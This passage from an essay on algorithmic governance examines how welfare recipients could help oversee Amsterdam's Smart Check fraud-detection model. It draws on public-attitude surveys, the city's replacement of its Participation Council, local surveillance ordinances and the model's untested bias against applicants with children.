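A panel drawn from the general public might have given different advice. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer for a human decision and getting a faster one from an AI that wrongly rejected more people. Benefit recipients were less willing than others to accept the AI. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when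 the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human made little difference.

Governments can also choose their advisers. Amsterdam's elected council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and nothing shows that the Participation Council was abolished for opposing it. The rules for its successor bar people whose membership of the old council has ended (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). This brings in new people but excludes those who had already learned how to question an algorithm. Under a later amendment, the successor also includes people whom the city's executive judges to have relevant experience, expertise or ties to recipients (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

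Officials can also easily ignore advice if they are only required to receive it. Saxena and colleagues describe stronger arrangements, such as contracts that require vendors to involve residents, and local surveillance laws like the Cambridge ordinance that Green uses as a model. At least 20 American jurisdictions had passed such laws by 2021, and they have slowed some police purchases. A similar law in Amsterdam might have forced a public debate about Smart Check before the pilot, although elected councillors could still have approved it over the recipients' objections.

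Even without a veto, recipients could help decide what counts as a failed test. Amsterdam did not check whether Smart Check was biased against applicants with children. The journalists later found that it was more likely to wrongly flag them. If the Participation Council had been able to choose some of the groups to test, it could have added parents, and the city might have found this bias before using the model on real applications.
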